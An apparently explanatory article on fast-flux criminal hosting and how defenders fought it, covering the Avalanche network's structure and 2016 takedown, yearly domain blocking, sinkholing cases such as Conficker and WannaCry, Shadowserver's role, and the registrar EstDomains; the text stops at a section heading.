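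Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes "ccweb", a long-standing host whose fast-flux network served the LockBit and Conti ransomware groups and the Gozi banking malware. The security company believes that a larger number of newcomers have replaced the few hosts that used to dominate the market. In September 2026 another vendor, Silent Push, announced that it had become a fast-flux customer to learn how the service worked. In *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux*, Kelly (2026) calls the operation the company found global, active and nearly impossible to detect, though this description also helps to sell detection products.

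### Is it a national security threat?

The NSA and its partners called fast flux a national security threat in the title of their April 2025 advisory. Dave Luber, the NSA's cybersecurity director, repeated the description in ITPro's *Warning issued over ‘fast flux’ techniques used to obscure malicious signals*. The agencies say fast flux has been used in Hive and Nefilim ransomware attacks, by the Russian hacking group Gamaredon and by several unnamed bulletproof hosts. They also warn that many organisations have a gap in their defences against it, and that some providers of protective DNS, which blocks malicious names at the resolver, may not detect it.

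The agencies do not estimate how many networks, domains or victims are involved. For their two ransomware examples, they cite material that security companies published in 2021 and 2023. They cite no survey or test to support the claim about gaps in defences, although it is plausible because botnets are hard to distinguish from CDNs.

The measurements don't suggest that fast flux is widespread. Researchers found a handful of botnets in 2008, two networks that became one in 2018, and a single network with about 3,000 addresses in 2024. All the studies could have missed networks, especially the later ones, which started from domains already known to be malicious. Still, the label is easier to defend if it's based on who the customers are. A network of 3,000 home computers is small, but it can hide the control servers of several ransomware groups at once, and Gamaredon's use of fast flux would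 concern governments even if nobody else used it.

Having few networks also helps defenders, because finding the machines one customer uses can lead them to other customers who share those machines. The agencies note that most malicious activity on these domains happens within a few days of first use, so early discovery matters. On 5 February 2025, Bitsight found a phishing domain aimed at owners of a cryptocurrency wallet by monitoring the network it already knew, two days after the domain was registered.

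## How was Avalanche taken down, and did it stay down?

Criminals rented Avalanche, a double-flux network, until 30 November 2016, when police and prosecutors from 30 countries dismantled it. Researchers could see most of the fast-flux networks described so far only from outside, through DNS lookups, but German investigators later gave a researcher access to part of their evidence on Avalanche. Miedema (2022), in *Behind the Botnet*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used server images, wiretaps and databases from 19 of the network's machines to reconstruct the business.

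The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, first saw the network in December 2008 and named it after the avalanche of phishing emails and sites it produced. The group blamed the network for two-thirds of all phishing attacks in the second half of 2009. Security companies briefly shut it down in November 2009. As banks tightened their checks on online payments, stolen passwords became less useful, and the operators turned to Zeus, malware that let them control a victim's computer remotely. They later rented the network to other criminals, and in 2015 and 2016 they advertised it on forums as a "fast fluxing bulletproof hosting service". By the end it had served more than 20 families of malware.

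### Inside the business

Avalanche had three layers of servers between them handling every connection from a victim:

| Layer | Machines | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First | Servers that the operators had broken into by exploiting weak passwords | Received victims' connections and DNS queries and passed them on |
| Second | Rented servers, almost all from different hosting companies | Collected traffic from the first layer and passed it further in |
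| Third | A central control server and the customers' own malware servers | Ran the network, issued commands and stored stolen data |

In 2009 the first layer was mostly home computers, like the networks the Honeynet Project studied. The later network used hacked servers, which should make better proxies because their owners rarely switch them off. The second layer made the network harder to trace, because an investigator who followed the traffic out of a first-layer machine found only another relay, often in another country. Miedema counted 16 second-layer servers, only two of which came from the same hosting company.

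The operators also sold domain names. When a customer asked for a name, the operators' software checked with a registrar that it was available, registered it and deducted the price from the customer's balance. The software could then link the name to a group of first-layer machines. The operators used nine registrars, two in the United States and one each in Hong Kong, China, Russia, Germany, Pakistan, Singapore and the Bahamas. If one started suspending names quickly, the operators could send their orders to the other eight.

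At the time, registrars published each domain owner's name and address in a public directory called WHOIS. Avalanche paid for privacy where a registrar offered it. Elsewhere the software filled in a false identity from a table of nearly 7,600, and Miedema found some of these identities in old WHOIS records. Because each domain had a different invented owner, an investigator who found one domain could not find others just by searching for the same name. A smaller table seems to have held the details of people whose credit cards had been stolen.

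Avalanche's operators ran software that copied the public blocklists of Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, and searched them for Avalanche's domains. The software had flagged 144 of the 916 domains in one database, or about 16%. Blocklisting a domain protected the people who used the list, but it also let the operators see which domains to replace.

### What the customers paid

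Miedema found 59 customers, who stayed for an average of 168 days. Some paid $25 for a domain and others paid $35. A server on the network cost $100 to $150, according to an FBI affidavit that Miedema cites.

The customers' recorded spending came to nearly $60,000. Miedema divides this by eight months to get $7,500 a month, but the entries span ten months, from 1 June 2015 to 4 April 2016, so the monthly figure should be about $6,000, or roughly $100 per customer. The charges mention 1,040 different domains. If customers paid once for each, domains brought in between $26,000 and $36,400, and the rest came from servers and other services.

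These sums are far smaller than the damage, which official estimates put at hundreds of millions of euros worldwide. They are probably also too low, because they come from a single database and would not include the operators' earnings from a second Avalanche network, which recruited money mules. Europol has said that more than 200 criminals used Avalanche over its lifetime, so the 59 customers are only part of the clientele. Still, the price list shows that a criminal could spend less than $200 on a domain and a server on a network that police needed four years to dismantle.

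### How investigators found the machines

German police opened their inquiry in 2012, after complaints about malware that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. They traced the spam that carried it to a set of servers, but the set changed every week or two. They needed a warrant to monitor a server, often from a foreign court. The German prosecutor, Frank Lange, told the magazine *Stern* that Americans just laugh when they get a letter from a German judge. When police did get access to a server, they often found its contents encrypted.

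The investigators kept following connections from server to server. In 2014 they found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords, and realised that Avalanche was a company serving other criminals. They began working with the FBI in June 2015, and together they identified 16 suspects and two administrators. Arresting the administrators became the main goal.

Avalanche's own health checks made the network easier to map. They worked like this:

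1. At regular intervals, the central control server requested a test website through the first- and second-layer machines.
2. Each machine was supposed to forward the request as it would a victim's.
3. The control server checked whether the request had arrived correctly and recorded the result, so that the operators could replace a machine that had failed.

A wiretap on any one of these machines would pick up the same request. Ordinary traffic through a proxy mixes victims and customers, but a request for the test website could only come from the network itself. The investigator could see which address sent the request and which received it next, and could then apply for wiretaps on both. Miedema concludes that repeating this could reveal the addresses, locations and roles of other servers in all three layers.

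Backups had a similar weakness. Another machine connected to the control server nine minutes before every odd hour and collected about the same amount of data each time. Encrypting the connection did not hide its timing or the two machines' addresses.

Miedema also looked for the administrators' own connections. Of 3,304 IP addresses that had used SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely, 339 seemed to be home or mobile connections in the European Union, whose users a court could have identified. That is about 10% of the addresses, though Miedema describes it as about 10% of connections. Some of these addresses may have belonged to strangers guessing passwords, which happens to almost any server on the internet, so this is weak evidence that the administrators were careless.

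Two German institutions, the Federal Office for Information Security and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, analysed more than 130 terabytes of captured data to identify the server structure, according to the official announcement, *Avalanche network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016). Miedema's 13 terabytes are therefore only a sample of what the investigators had.

### Computing a year of names

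Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because the malware on victims' computers used domain generation algorithms (DGAs). Anyone who still had the algorithm could have registered one of the next day's names, pointed it to a new server and regained control of the infected machines.

The names were predictable, however. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* that a DGA starts from inputs that both the malware and its owner know, such as the date, a list of top-level domains and a starting number. Someone who has worked out the algorithm can enter future dates and list the names the malware will generate. This fails if an input can't be known in advance, as with the Bedep malware, which uses currency exchange rates. None of the malware families on Avalanche used such inputs.

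Some of the algorithms produced long strings of letters and digits. The Matsnu family's algorithm joined dictionary words into names such as researchmadness.com. A name could be valid for a single day, as with Nymaim, or indefinitely, as with Tiny Banker.

Fraunhofer FKIE computed the names that the malware might use over the following year. There were about 832,000 of them, in 60 top-level domains under 57 jurisdictions, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018). The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, then helped to find a legal or technical way to deal with every name. The partners obtained court orders where courts could issue them, and relied on registries to act voluntarily elsewhere. ICANN supported the work, as did the Registrar of Last Resort, a non-profit registrar that Shadowserver had set up in 2014 to deal with abused names.

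The list had to be nearly complete, because a botnet's owner needs only one working name. If each of the 60 top-level domains had a 99% chance of having all its names blocked in time, independently of the others, the chance of success in all 60 would be about 55% (0.99^60). One failure wouldn't revive all of Avalanche, since each algorithm has its own list of top-level domains, but it could return thousands of computers to the criminals behind one malware family.

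### The operation of 30 November 2016

The police ran the final operation from Europol's headquarters in The Hague over three days. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) gives the results:

- Police arrested five people and searched 37 premises.
- They seized 39 servers.
- Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse reports.
- Registries blocked more than 800,000 domains or redirected them to sinkholes.

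The partners had to do all of this at about the same time. If police had seized the servers first, administrators who were still free could have restored a backup elsewhere and registered one of the next day's names. If the registries had acted weeks earlier, the administrators would have had time to destroy evidence or send new instructions to infected computers through names that still worked.

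The takedown left victims' computers infected, as Shadowserver warned, so it would last only as long as the criminals could not obtain a working domain name.

### Names that nobody had registered

The seized databases contained far fewer domains than descriptions of the operation often suggested were in use. Miedema found 3,460 different domains in the registration database, and the operators' traffic records covered almost 60,000. Britain's National Crime Agency, however, said that criminals had used Avalanche to host as many as 800,000 domains at a time, as Krebs on Security (2016) reported. That figure is close to the number of names that the malware could compute for the coming year, so the agency probably confused those with names in use.

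To call the 832,000 domains "seized" is misleading for the same reason. Le Pochat and colleagues, who had access to the investigators' decisions, describe three possible actions:

- If nobody had registered a name, its registry blocked it so that nobody could.
- If the owner appeared to be a criminal, the authorities seized the name and pointed it at a sinkhole.
- If the owner appeared to be honest, or was a security organisation that already ran a sinkhole, they left the name alone.

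Almost all the names were unregistered. In the 2017 round, only 3,719 of roughly 848,000 listed names, or 0.44%, had an owner. Investigators judged 1,145 of those to be malicious, about one in 740 of all the names on the list. The operation therefore consisted mostly of preventing registrations. This is easier to justify than taking property from people, since an unregistered name has no owner to harm. It is also much easier for a registry, which can load a list of names into its system without investigating each one.

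### How to avoid seizing an honest owner's name

Most of the effort went into the few thousand names that had owners. An algorithm that generates hundreds of thousands of names will sometimes generate one that someone already uses legitimately. Nymaim's algorithm, for example, generated arbres.com (French for "trees") for 9 March 2018. Some of the malware also contained the real address of the car-rental company Sixt and altered DNS lookups on the infected computer so that traffic apparently bound for Sixt went to a criminal's server.

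Innocent owners outnumbered criminals in all three rounds that Le Pochat and colleagues studied:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest owner | 1,397 | 1,014 | 4,945 |
| Malicious owner | 1,145 | 402 | 1,053 |
| Already in a sinkhole | 1,177 | 594 | 2,293 |
| Total with an owner | 3,719 | 2,010 | 8,291 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from the investigators' decisions, and those for 2019 from the researchers' own classification. If the authorities had seized every name that wasn't already in a sinkhole, 55% of the affected owners would have been innocent in 2017, and 82% in 2019. An owner who loses a domain by mistake may have to wait a long time to get it back, and the researchers cite complaints suggesting that this happened to some people in the Avalanche operation. Failing to seize a malicious domain is also serious, because it could return a botnet to its owner.

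Prosecutors made the first decisions by hand. Le Pochat and colleagues wanted to automate most of the work, but they could not rely on the usual signs of a malicious domain. Random-looking names were not a useful sign, because an algorithm had generated every name on the list. The malware would not contact most of the names until months later, so there was no criminal traffic to detect. The researchers could not visit the sites, because that might have alerted the owners. They also could not look for people who registered hundreds of names at once, because a botnet's owner needs to register only a few.

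They looked instead for signs that somebody had invested in the name. Their model uses 36 measurements, including the name's length, the number of DNS queries for it and whether the Internet Archive had saved any of its pages. The two most useful were the registration's total length, from start to expiry, and its age on the day of the takedown. Honest owners tend to keep a domain for years, while criminals tend to register one shortly before the malware is due to contact it.

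The model was much less reliable from one year to the next than within a single year. When the researchers trained it on part of the 2018 names and tested it on the rest, it agreed with the investigators on 96.3%. When they trained it on the 2017 names and tested it on those from 2018, agreement fell to 84.3%. They made two changes:

1. They added a random 15% of the 2018 names, with the investigators' decisions, to the training data. This raised accuracy to 86.4%.
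2. They let the model decide only the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a person. Accuracy rose to 97.6%, and the model still saved 66.2% of the manual work.

The 97.6% is therefore the combined score of people and software. It is also slightly inflated, because the test treats the investigators' decisions as correct, so every name sent to a person counted as right, even if the investigator misjudged it.

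At the reported error rates, the combined method would have seized about 23 names from honest owners in 2018 and missed about 10 malicious ones. Investigators can reduce these errors by checking more names by hand. With an error tolerance of 2%, the method reduced manual work by 76.9% in the 2019 round, leaving roughly 1,400 of 5,998 names to check. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the model could have classified only about a third of the 2018 names without manual review.

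A criminal could try to look honest by registering a name years before the malware uses it, but that means paying more fees and giving investigators more time to find the name. The model also depends on WHOIS records, and its accuracy fell most when the researchers removed them. Since 2018, European privacy rules have led registries to hide much of the personal information in these records, but this should not affect the two most useful measurements, which rely only on dates.

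### Renewing the block every year

The first list covered only one year, and the malware would go on computing names after that. Many victims had not cleaned their computers either. According to ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet*, as many as 55% of the devices that Avalanche had infected were thought to be infected still, almost a year later. The partners therefore had to repeat the work:

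| Round | Names on the list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 832,000 in 60 top-level domains | First operation |
| November 2017 | 840,000 or 848,000 | Andromeda added |
| Late 2018 | 854,000 in 78 top-level domains | Court orders from the United States only |
| 2019 | Almost 2 million | Names computed five years ahead |

Shadowserver has published both figures for 2017. Le Pochat and colleagues put the total for all four rounds at more than 4.3 million.

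Andromeda was malware that stole data and installed up to 80 other kinds of malware on victims' computers. It had also used Avalanche, but the partners left it out of the 2016 operation because the FBI was still investigating it. On 29 November 2017 they took down Andromeda's seven control servers, in six countries, and redirected 1,500 of its domains to sinkholes under court orders. Police in Belarus arrested a suspect the same day. Dark Reading's *FBI, Europol, Microsoft, ESET Team Up* reported that Microsoft also took legal action, and that information from the Avalanche case had helped the new operation.

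Andromeda was much larger than everything the first operation had covered. In the first year, about 100,000 different IP addresses a day had contacted the Avalanche sinkholes. About 2 million Andromeda addresses contacted them in the first 48 hours of the new operation, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017). The number of addresses can differ from the number of computers, but not by enough to explain such a large increase.

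In 2017 the partners could not acquire one .ru domain that Andromeda used, because it had been removed from sale after earlier action against the botnet. It came back on the market in August 2018, and Shadowserver bought it and pointed it at a sinkhole. More than 2 million additional addresses began to connect. Until then, these machines had been trying to reach a domain that nobody controlled, so they were harmless, but the people trying to warn their owners could not see them. A criminal who bought the domain first would have gained access to all of them. Shadowserver then lost the domain for part of October and November because somebody in Russia had mistakenly reported it for abuse.

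The discovery helped to persuade the police to run a third round, which they had hoped to avoid. By then the partners could no longer get court orders in Germany, where the case had begun, and had to rely on American ones, which do not bind most foreign registries. ICANN, the police and the Registrar of Last Resort therefore had to ask the registries for help, with supporting letters from the German prosecutor. The registries agreed, and the partners gained control of 854,000 more names. But the block depends on goodwill in 78 top-level domains every November, and it could easily fail in one of them.

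This may be why the 2019 round covered the next five years. The partners had to ask less often, but their decisions about owners became less reliable, because a name can change hands in five years. If an honest owner lets a name lapse in 2022, a criminal could buy it before the malware starts trying to contact it in 2024. The list was shorter than expected, with about 400,000 names for each year covered, less than half the earlier rate. The partners may have dropped some families, or counted names with no expiry date only once.

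### When the five years ran out

The 2019 list covered names up to 2024, and it is unclear whether anybody renewed it. The danger of a lapse depends mainly on how many computers are still infected. In January 2020, more than 2 million addresses were still contacting the Avalanche sinkholes. If 55% of infections survived each year, as in the first year after the takedown, that number would have fallen to about 100,000 by January 2025. The real number may well be higher, since Shadowserver called the clean-up of Andromeda disappointingly slow.

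Even 100,000 infected machines would be valuable to a criminal who could reach them by registering one cheap domain name. He would need to know the algorithm that generates the names, but researchers have worked out and catalogued many such algorithms, so people other than the original operators could compute the names. However, computers that have been infected since 2016 are old. Many will be switched off for good, and the rest may be too slow, or too rarely used for banking, to earn much.

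### The operators and their customers

Gennady Kapkanov, a Russian, allegedly led Avalanche. He allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through his front door at the police who came to arrest him in Ukraine, then tried to escape, according to Krebs on Security (2018). The site was still covering his case more than a year after the raid, and it is unclear how the case ended.

Belarus had released the Andromeda suspect, Sergey Yarets, known online as Ar3s, by August 2018 with "nothing more than a slap on the wrist", according to a Bleeping Computer article reproduced in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. In May 2019 the US Department of Justice announced indictments of some of Avalanche's customers over GozNym, banking malware that had used the network. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes the indictments as a consequence of the Avalanche operations.

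Avalanche does not seem to have come back. The police had its servers and records, and no registry would sell the domain names that its infected machines tried to contact. But the operation did not end the demand for such a service, and its customers could use other networks. Nymaim and SmokeLoader, two of the malware families on Shadowserver's 2016 list, later turned up on other fast-flux networks.

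## What does sinkholing a seized domain achieve?

After the Avalanche operation, infected computers kept looking up the domain names their malware gave them, and many of those names now led to defenders' sinkholes. A sinkhole cuts the criminal off from the infected computers and helps defenders warn the victims, but it does not remove the malware.

### From a seized name to a warning

1. Defenders gain control of the name. If nobody owns it, they register it. Otherwise they need a court order or the agreement of the registrar or registry.
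2. The registrar or registry replaces the domain's name servers with the sinkhole operator's. Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, give the example of msofwarestore.com, which moved from its registrar's name servers to two under fbi-cyber.net. Its IP address changed as well.
3. An infected computer looks up the name, receives the sinkhole's address and connects to ask for instructions.
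4. The sinkhole records the computer's IP address and the time, and gives it no criminal orders. Some sinkholes imitate the criminal's server, so that the malware does not go on to try another domain.
5. The operator sorts the records by network and sends them to the network owners and national response teams responsible.
6. An internet provider matches the address and time to a customer and tells him that his computer is infected.

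The customer then has to clean the computer, and this step often fails. A defender could in theory order the malware to delete itself, but that would mean running commands on strangers' machines and might damage them.

### Conficker after the criminals had gone

The longest record of what happens to sinkholed machines comes from Conficker, a worm that generated up to 50,000 domain names a day. In early 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names before the worm's author could use them. After the author released the version that generated this many names, the group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Internet providers used the sinkhole records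 to find infected computers, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009).

The group mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers reach part of the botnet. According to the Rendon Group, nearly a million computers received the new version. In April the attackers used that version to install a program selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

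The attackers later abandoned the botnet, so any further decline had to come from people cleaning or replacing their computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured this decline in sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. The sinkholes recorded 223 million different IP addresses in 2009 alone, far more than the number of infected machines. A home connection in Germany typically received a new address every 24 hours, so one computer could appear seven times in a week's count, while a connection in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but allows fair comparisons between countries.

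Infections did not peak until around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group had started blocking names. Conficker spread directly from one Windows computer to another and did not need its author for that, so a sinkhole could not stop it. After the peak, the number of infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. If the rate stays constant, the decline takes this long:

| Fall per year | Time until half the infections are gone | Time until 90% are gone |
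|---|---|---|
| 23% (slow countries) | 2.7 years | 8.8 years |
| 37% (median) | 1.5 years | about 5 years |
| 50% (fast countries) | 1 year | 3.3 years |

Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended. In many countries the infections disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, so people with infected computers were less likely than others to upgrade.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries (p = 0.54). Some providers may have ignored the reports because a botnet without a controller seemed harmless. Two North American providers that did warn customers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the notices and others were soon infected again. Conficker also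 turned off Windows updates and blocked access to security websites, which made it harder to remove even for owners who wanted to.

Ignoring the machines still infected with Conficker was probably a mistake. Over six weeks in 2014, about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. That figure is uncertain because machines change addresses and share them, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is high, since each botnet had infected only a small share of internet users. Finland, where providers and the authorities had been notifying victims since 2005, had consistently low infection rates, so a long effort may help even though the newer anti-botnet centres had no visible effect.

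### The name that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, spread around the world on Friday 12 May 2017. A British researcher known as MalwareTech found an unregistered domain name in its code. Domain Incite reported that he thought it might be for command and control and registered it for about ten dollars. WannaCry contacted that name before doing anything else and stopped if it got an answer, so registering the name stopped the worm from spreading. MalwareTech realised this only later, and titled his account *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

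According to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017), researchers register malware domains so often that somebody was bound to register WannaCry's. Registering it had an unusual effect. WannaCry's authors may have wanted a way to stop the worm. They may also have wanted to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer any internet request, even for names that don't exist.

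MalwareTech also used the sinkhole for its ordinary purpose, sending the addresses that contacted it to the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation so that they could notify the victims (Darknet, 2017). Two days later a version with a different domain appeared, and *WannaCry New Variants Detected* (2017) reports that its author registered that domain the same day.

Suspending the name would also have cut off the criminal behind most malware, but it would have switched WannaCry back on, because the worm stopped only when it got an answer from the domain. A reader commenting on an article by Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, warned companies that WannaCry would carry on if their DNS filter blocked the name without directing it to a working web server. Somebody therefore has to keep both the name and the server running for as long as infected machines remain.

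### Which names did defenders miss?

A sinkhole receives traffic only for the names that defenders have found. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), checked how complete three Microsoft takedowns had been. They took the domains in the court orders and searched old DNS records for other domains that had used the same IP addresses in the week before each takedown. From these they picked out the domains that known malware had contacted, and those that a reputation system rated as probably malicious. They then compared how often people looked up each group and how often they looked up the domains that Microsoft had disabled or sinkholed. A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed something:

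| Takedown | Domains linked to known malware | Domains with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The first column is the stronger evidence, because a bad reputation doesn't prove that a domain belonged to the botnet. By that measure, the Kelihos and Zeus operations were fairly complete, but the 3322.org operation missed most of the activity. Microsoft took over the name servers for every address ending in 3322.org and sinkholed the addresses it considered malicious. The rest, probably including some malicious ones, continued to work and had better name servers than before.

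Even a complete list of domains is not enough if the malware has another way to reach its owner. Kelihos could also pass commands between infected machines, and new versions appeared soon after the takedown. Nadji and colleagues tested malware from 45 active botnets by making their usual domains appear dead. They concluded that DNS action alone could probably disable 42 of them, since only three had a domain generation algorithm or a peer-to-peer backup. However, the paper's table shows that 17 of the 42 had a fixed list of reserve domains or addresses, which defenders would also have to find and seize, although the paper describes all 42 as having no contingency plan.

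Defenders can also lose a domain after seizing it. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to give their domains back.

More recent operations have had the same problem when the operators remained free. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners acted against about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and redirected more than half of them to Microsoft's sinkholes. Microsoft had counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the preceding two months. Lumma was active again within weeks, on new infrastructure. A sinkhole is also less useful against password stealers, because the passwords may be gone before anyone seizes the domain. Police do not always rely mainly on seizing domains. In November 2025 Operation Endgame, a series of police actions that Europol coordinates, took down more than 1,000 servers but seized only 20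 domains.

### The charity that runs many of the sinkholes

Much of this work depends on the Shadowserver Foundation. Volunteers started it in 2004, and it now has a full-time staff, according to Shadowserver's *Who We Are*. It sends free daily reports on infected and vulnerable machines. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that in 2020 it served 107 national response teams and about 4,600 network owners. In July 2026 Shadowserver (2026) said that it supported more than 10,000 organisations, including 201 national teams covering 175 countries and territories, and that it sinkholed hundreds of botnets. Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds* reports a staff of about 30 for this work.

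Shadowserver's Registrar of Last Resort quarantines domains used for spam, phishing, malware and botnet control, according to Addis's *Introducing… The Registrar of Last Resort* (2016). Addis illustrates the need for it with CryptoLocker, malware that could generate 1,000 domain names a day across seven top-level domains. An ordinary registrar makes money from customers who want working domains, so it has little reason to hold thousands that must never go back to their owners.

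Quarantining domains can distort malware statistics for registrars. In Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Domain Registrars* (2024), the Registrar of Last Resort ranks first for reported malware domains, with 8,672 in three months, nearly four times as many as Namecheap in second place. Criminals can't use this registrar, and most of its domains are presumably in quarantine and harmless, so its rank is not evidence of negligence.

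Shadowserver nearly had to stop in 2020. Its American data centre had come to depend on Cisco, which said at the end of February that it could no longer be the main sponsor. Four of the seven staff whom sponsors had lent to the American operation left at once. The foundation had until 26 May to move about 1,300 servers out. It appealed for $2.1 million to cover the move and the rest of the year, and warned that millions of victims protected by its sinkholes might lose that protection.

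Shadowserver secured the money and the space in time. The deadline moved to the end of August because of the pandemic, and the data-centre company Digital Realty offered space in Oakland, according to Converge Digest's *Digital Realty to host The Shadowserver Foundation* (2020). The antivirus company Trend Micro pledged $600,000 over three years, according to press coverage that Shadowserver reproduces. Spread evenly, that would be $200,000 a year, about a tenth of what the foundation needed for 2020.

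If the sinkholes had shut down, criminals would not have regained the machines immediately, because the defenders would still have owned the domain names. The Conficker sinkholes went offline several times, once for several weeks, and afterwards about as many machines connected as before. The greater danger would have come later, as the registrations lapsed. Victims would also have stopped receiving warnings.

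Since October 2022 the foundation's main income has come from an alliance of partners, so it no longer relies on a single sponsor. Partners can influence its operations and help decide which threats it deals with next. This slightly weakens its claim to be a neutral third party, although a group of sponsors should have less power over it than Cisco could have had.

### Bystanders and victims' data

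A defender who takes over a whole domain also takes over the traffic of legitimate users of its subdomains. In June 2014, a Nevada court let Microsoft take control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives home computers a fixed name even when their addresses change. Criminals were using some of the subdomains to control malware. Microsoft meant to sinkhole those subdomains and pass on everyone else's traffic, but its servers failed to pass that traffic on. No-IP said that 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days and settled with No-IP.

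No-IP argued that it would have closed the criminal accounts if Microsoft had asked. Asking would have been the better first step with a cooperative company, since only No-IP could disable single subdomains without affecting the others. A provider can keep such a request secret, so the risk that a warning would give the criminals time to move justifies secrecy towards them and their customers, but not towards the provider.

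The No-IP and 3322.org cases show errors in opposite directions. Nadji and colleagues calculated that seizing every domain connected to the servers in the 3322.org case would have affected about 655 times as many lookups as Microsoft's sinkhole did, though only about 6% of those domains looked malicious. The researchers proposed that independent arbitrators, like those who settle trademark disputes over domain names, review takedowns faster and more cheaply than a court. They also worried about weak oversight. In the Zeus case, Microsoft sinkholed names that were not in the court order and apparently took some from another defender's sinkhole.

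Sinkhole records raise a privacy problem because they list people whose computers are open to attack. If the malware steals passwords, it may send those to the sinkhole too. The victims have not agreed to this, and the national response team that receives the data is often part of the government. But a provider needs the IP address and time to identify the customer to warn. Defenders can limit the risk by keeping only what the warning requires and sending it only to the network concerned. Some participants in the Conficker working group never handed over the records from domains they controlled, and members later recommended a trusted, neutral sinkhole with monitored rules on sharing.

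### Keeping the names for years

Infected machines can keep trying to reach a seized domain long after police have closed the case. The FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, malware that infects routers and similar devices, in May 2018. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* shows that the foundation was still sending daily reports on VPNFilter in February 2022.

Many defenders give up names much sooner. Alowaisheq and colleagues identified 625,692 taken-down domains and found that takedowns lasted two years on average. At Conficker's median rate of decline, about 39% of the infected machines would still be trying to contact their controller after two years. More than 14% of the domains taken down in the last ten months of the study were already available to buy again. Criminals had bought some back, including ugnazi.com, which defenders took down in 2012 and the attacker registered again in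 2017.

Defenders also have to renew the domains of their own name servers. The Conficker Working Group let three of these domains expire in 2011, and the buyers gained control of the traffic for more than 30,000 seized domains. The FBI stopped using a commercial DNS service but left a seized domain pointing at it, so researchers were able to take over the domain and send its visitors to their own server.

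Preventing these failures costs little compared with a police operation. Registries sometimes waive their fees for seized names, and a registrar such as the Registrar of Last Resort can renew them together. If malware computes a name for a single day, defenders can let it go the day after, but they have to keep a name written permanently into the malware until the last infected machine is gone. Asghari and colleagues recommended that anti-botnet programmes pay for sinkholes over the long term.

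## What did removing the registrar EstDomains change?

Most of the takedowns described so far needed a registrar or registry to cooperate, either voluntarily or under a court order. Some registrars ignored complaints so consistently that spammers and malware writers sought them out. In November 2008 ICANN closed one of the most notorious, EstDomains, by withdrawing its accreditation. EstDomains managed about 281,000 domain names, and nearly all of them were still active a week later under another registrar.

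### What makes a registrar bulletproof

The clearest sign of a bulletproof registrar is that it doesn't act on complaints. In 2008 LegitScript, which verifies online pharmacies, and the anti-spam group KnujOn asked EstDomains to close an unlicensed site that sold steroids. EstDomains never replied and the site stayed up, according to a post on an ICANN mailing list, *Washington Post to expose ICANN registrar ESTDomains* (2008). The post also mentions reports that fast-flux domains linked to the Storm botnet used the same registrar.

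Some registrars also accept any name and address a customer gives them. Spamhaus (2009) reported that CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn domain, had criticised Xinnet.com and several other Chinese registrars for excessive errors in their customers' details. If nobody checks these details, a customer who loses one domain name can register another under a different identity.

Resellers make it harder to say who is responsible, because the reseller knows the customer but only the registrar can suspend the name. Some "Chinese" registrars had subcontractors in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to the blog post *Ding Dong The Witch Is Dead!* (2008). Russian criminals could use these subcontractors to register domains that appeared to come from China.

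None of this proves that a registrar is helping criminals. Registrars earn money from registrations and spend it on handling complaints, so a careless company can look much like a corrupt one. The difference may show only under pressure. Researchers criticised Directi, a large Indian registrar, for its dealings with EstDomains and for allowing abuse of its own services. Directi said it would cut ties with EstDomains, as eWeek's *Registrars Take Heed of Researchers* reported, and then suspended more than 175,000 domains. About 125,000 of the suspended names had come through a small group of resellers, including Vivids Media and Klikdomains, according to HostExploit's *Enemy Within* (2008). HostExploit, a research group that had criticised Directi, was by then working with it.

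EstDomains denied any wrongdoing and promised to fight malware. But an Estonian court had convicted its president, Vladimir Tsastsin, of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery in February 2008. He later pleaded guilty in New York over a malware scheme that had begun in 2007, while he was running the registrar. Neither conviction was for how EstDomains handled complaints, but together they make it hard to believe that the company merely neglected them.

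### How ICANN ended the contract

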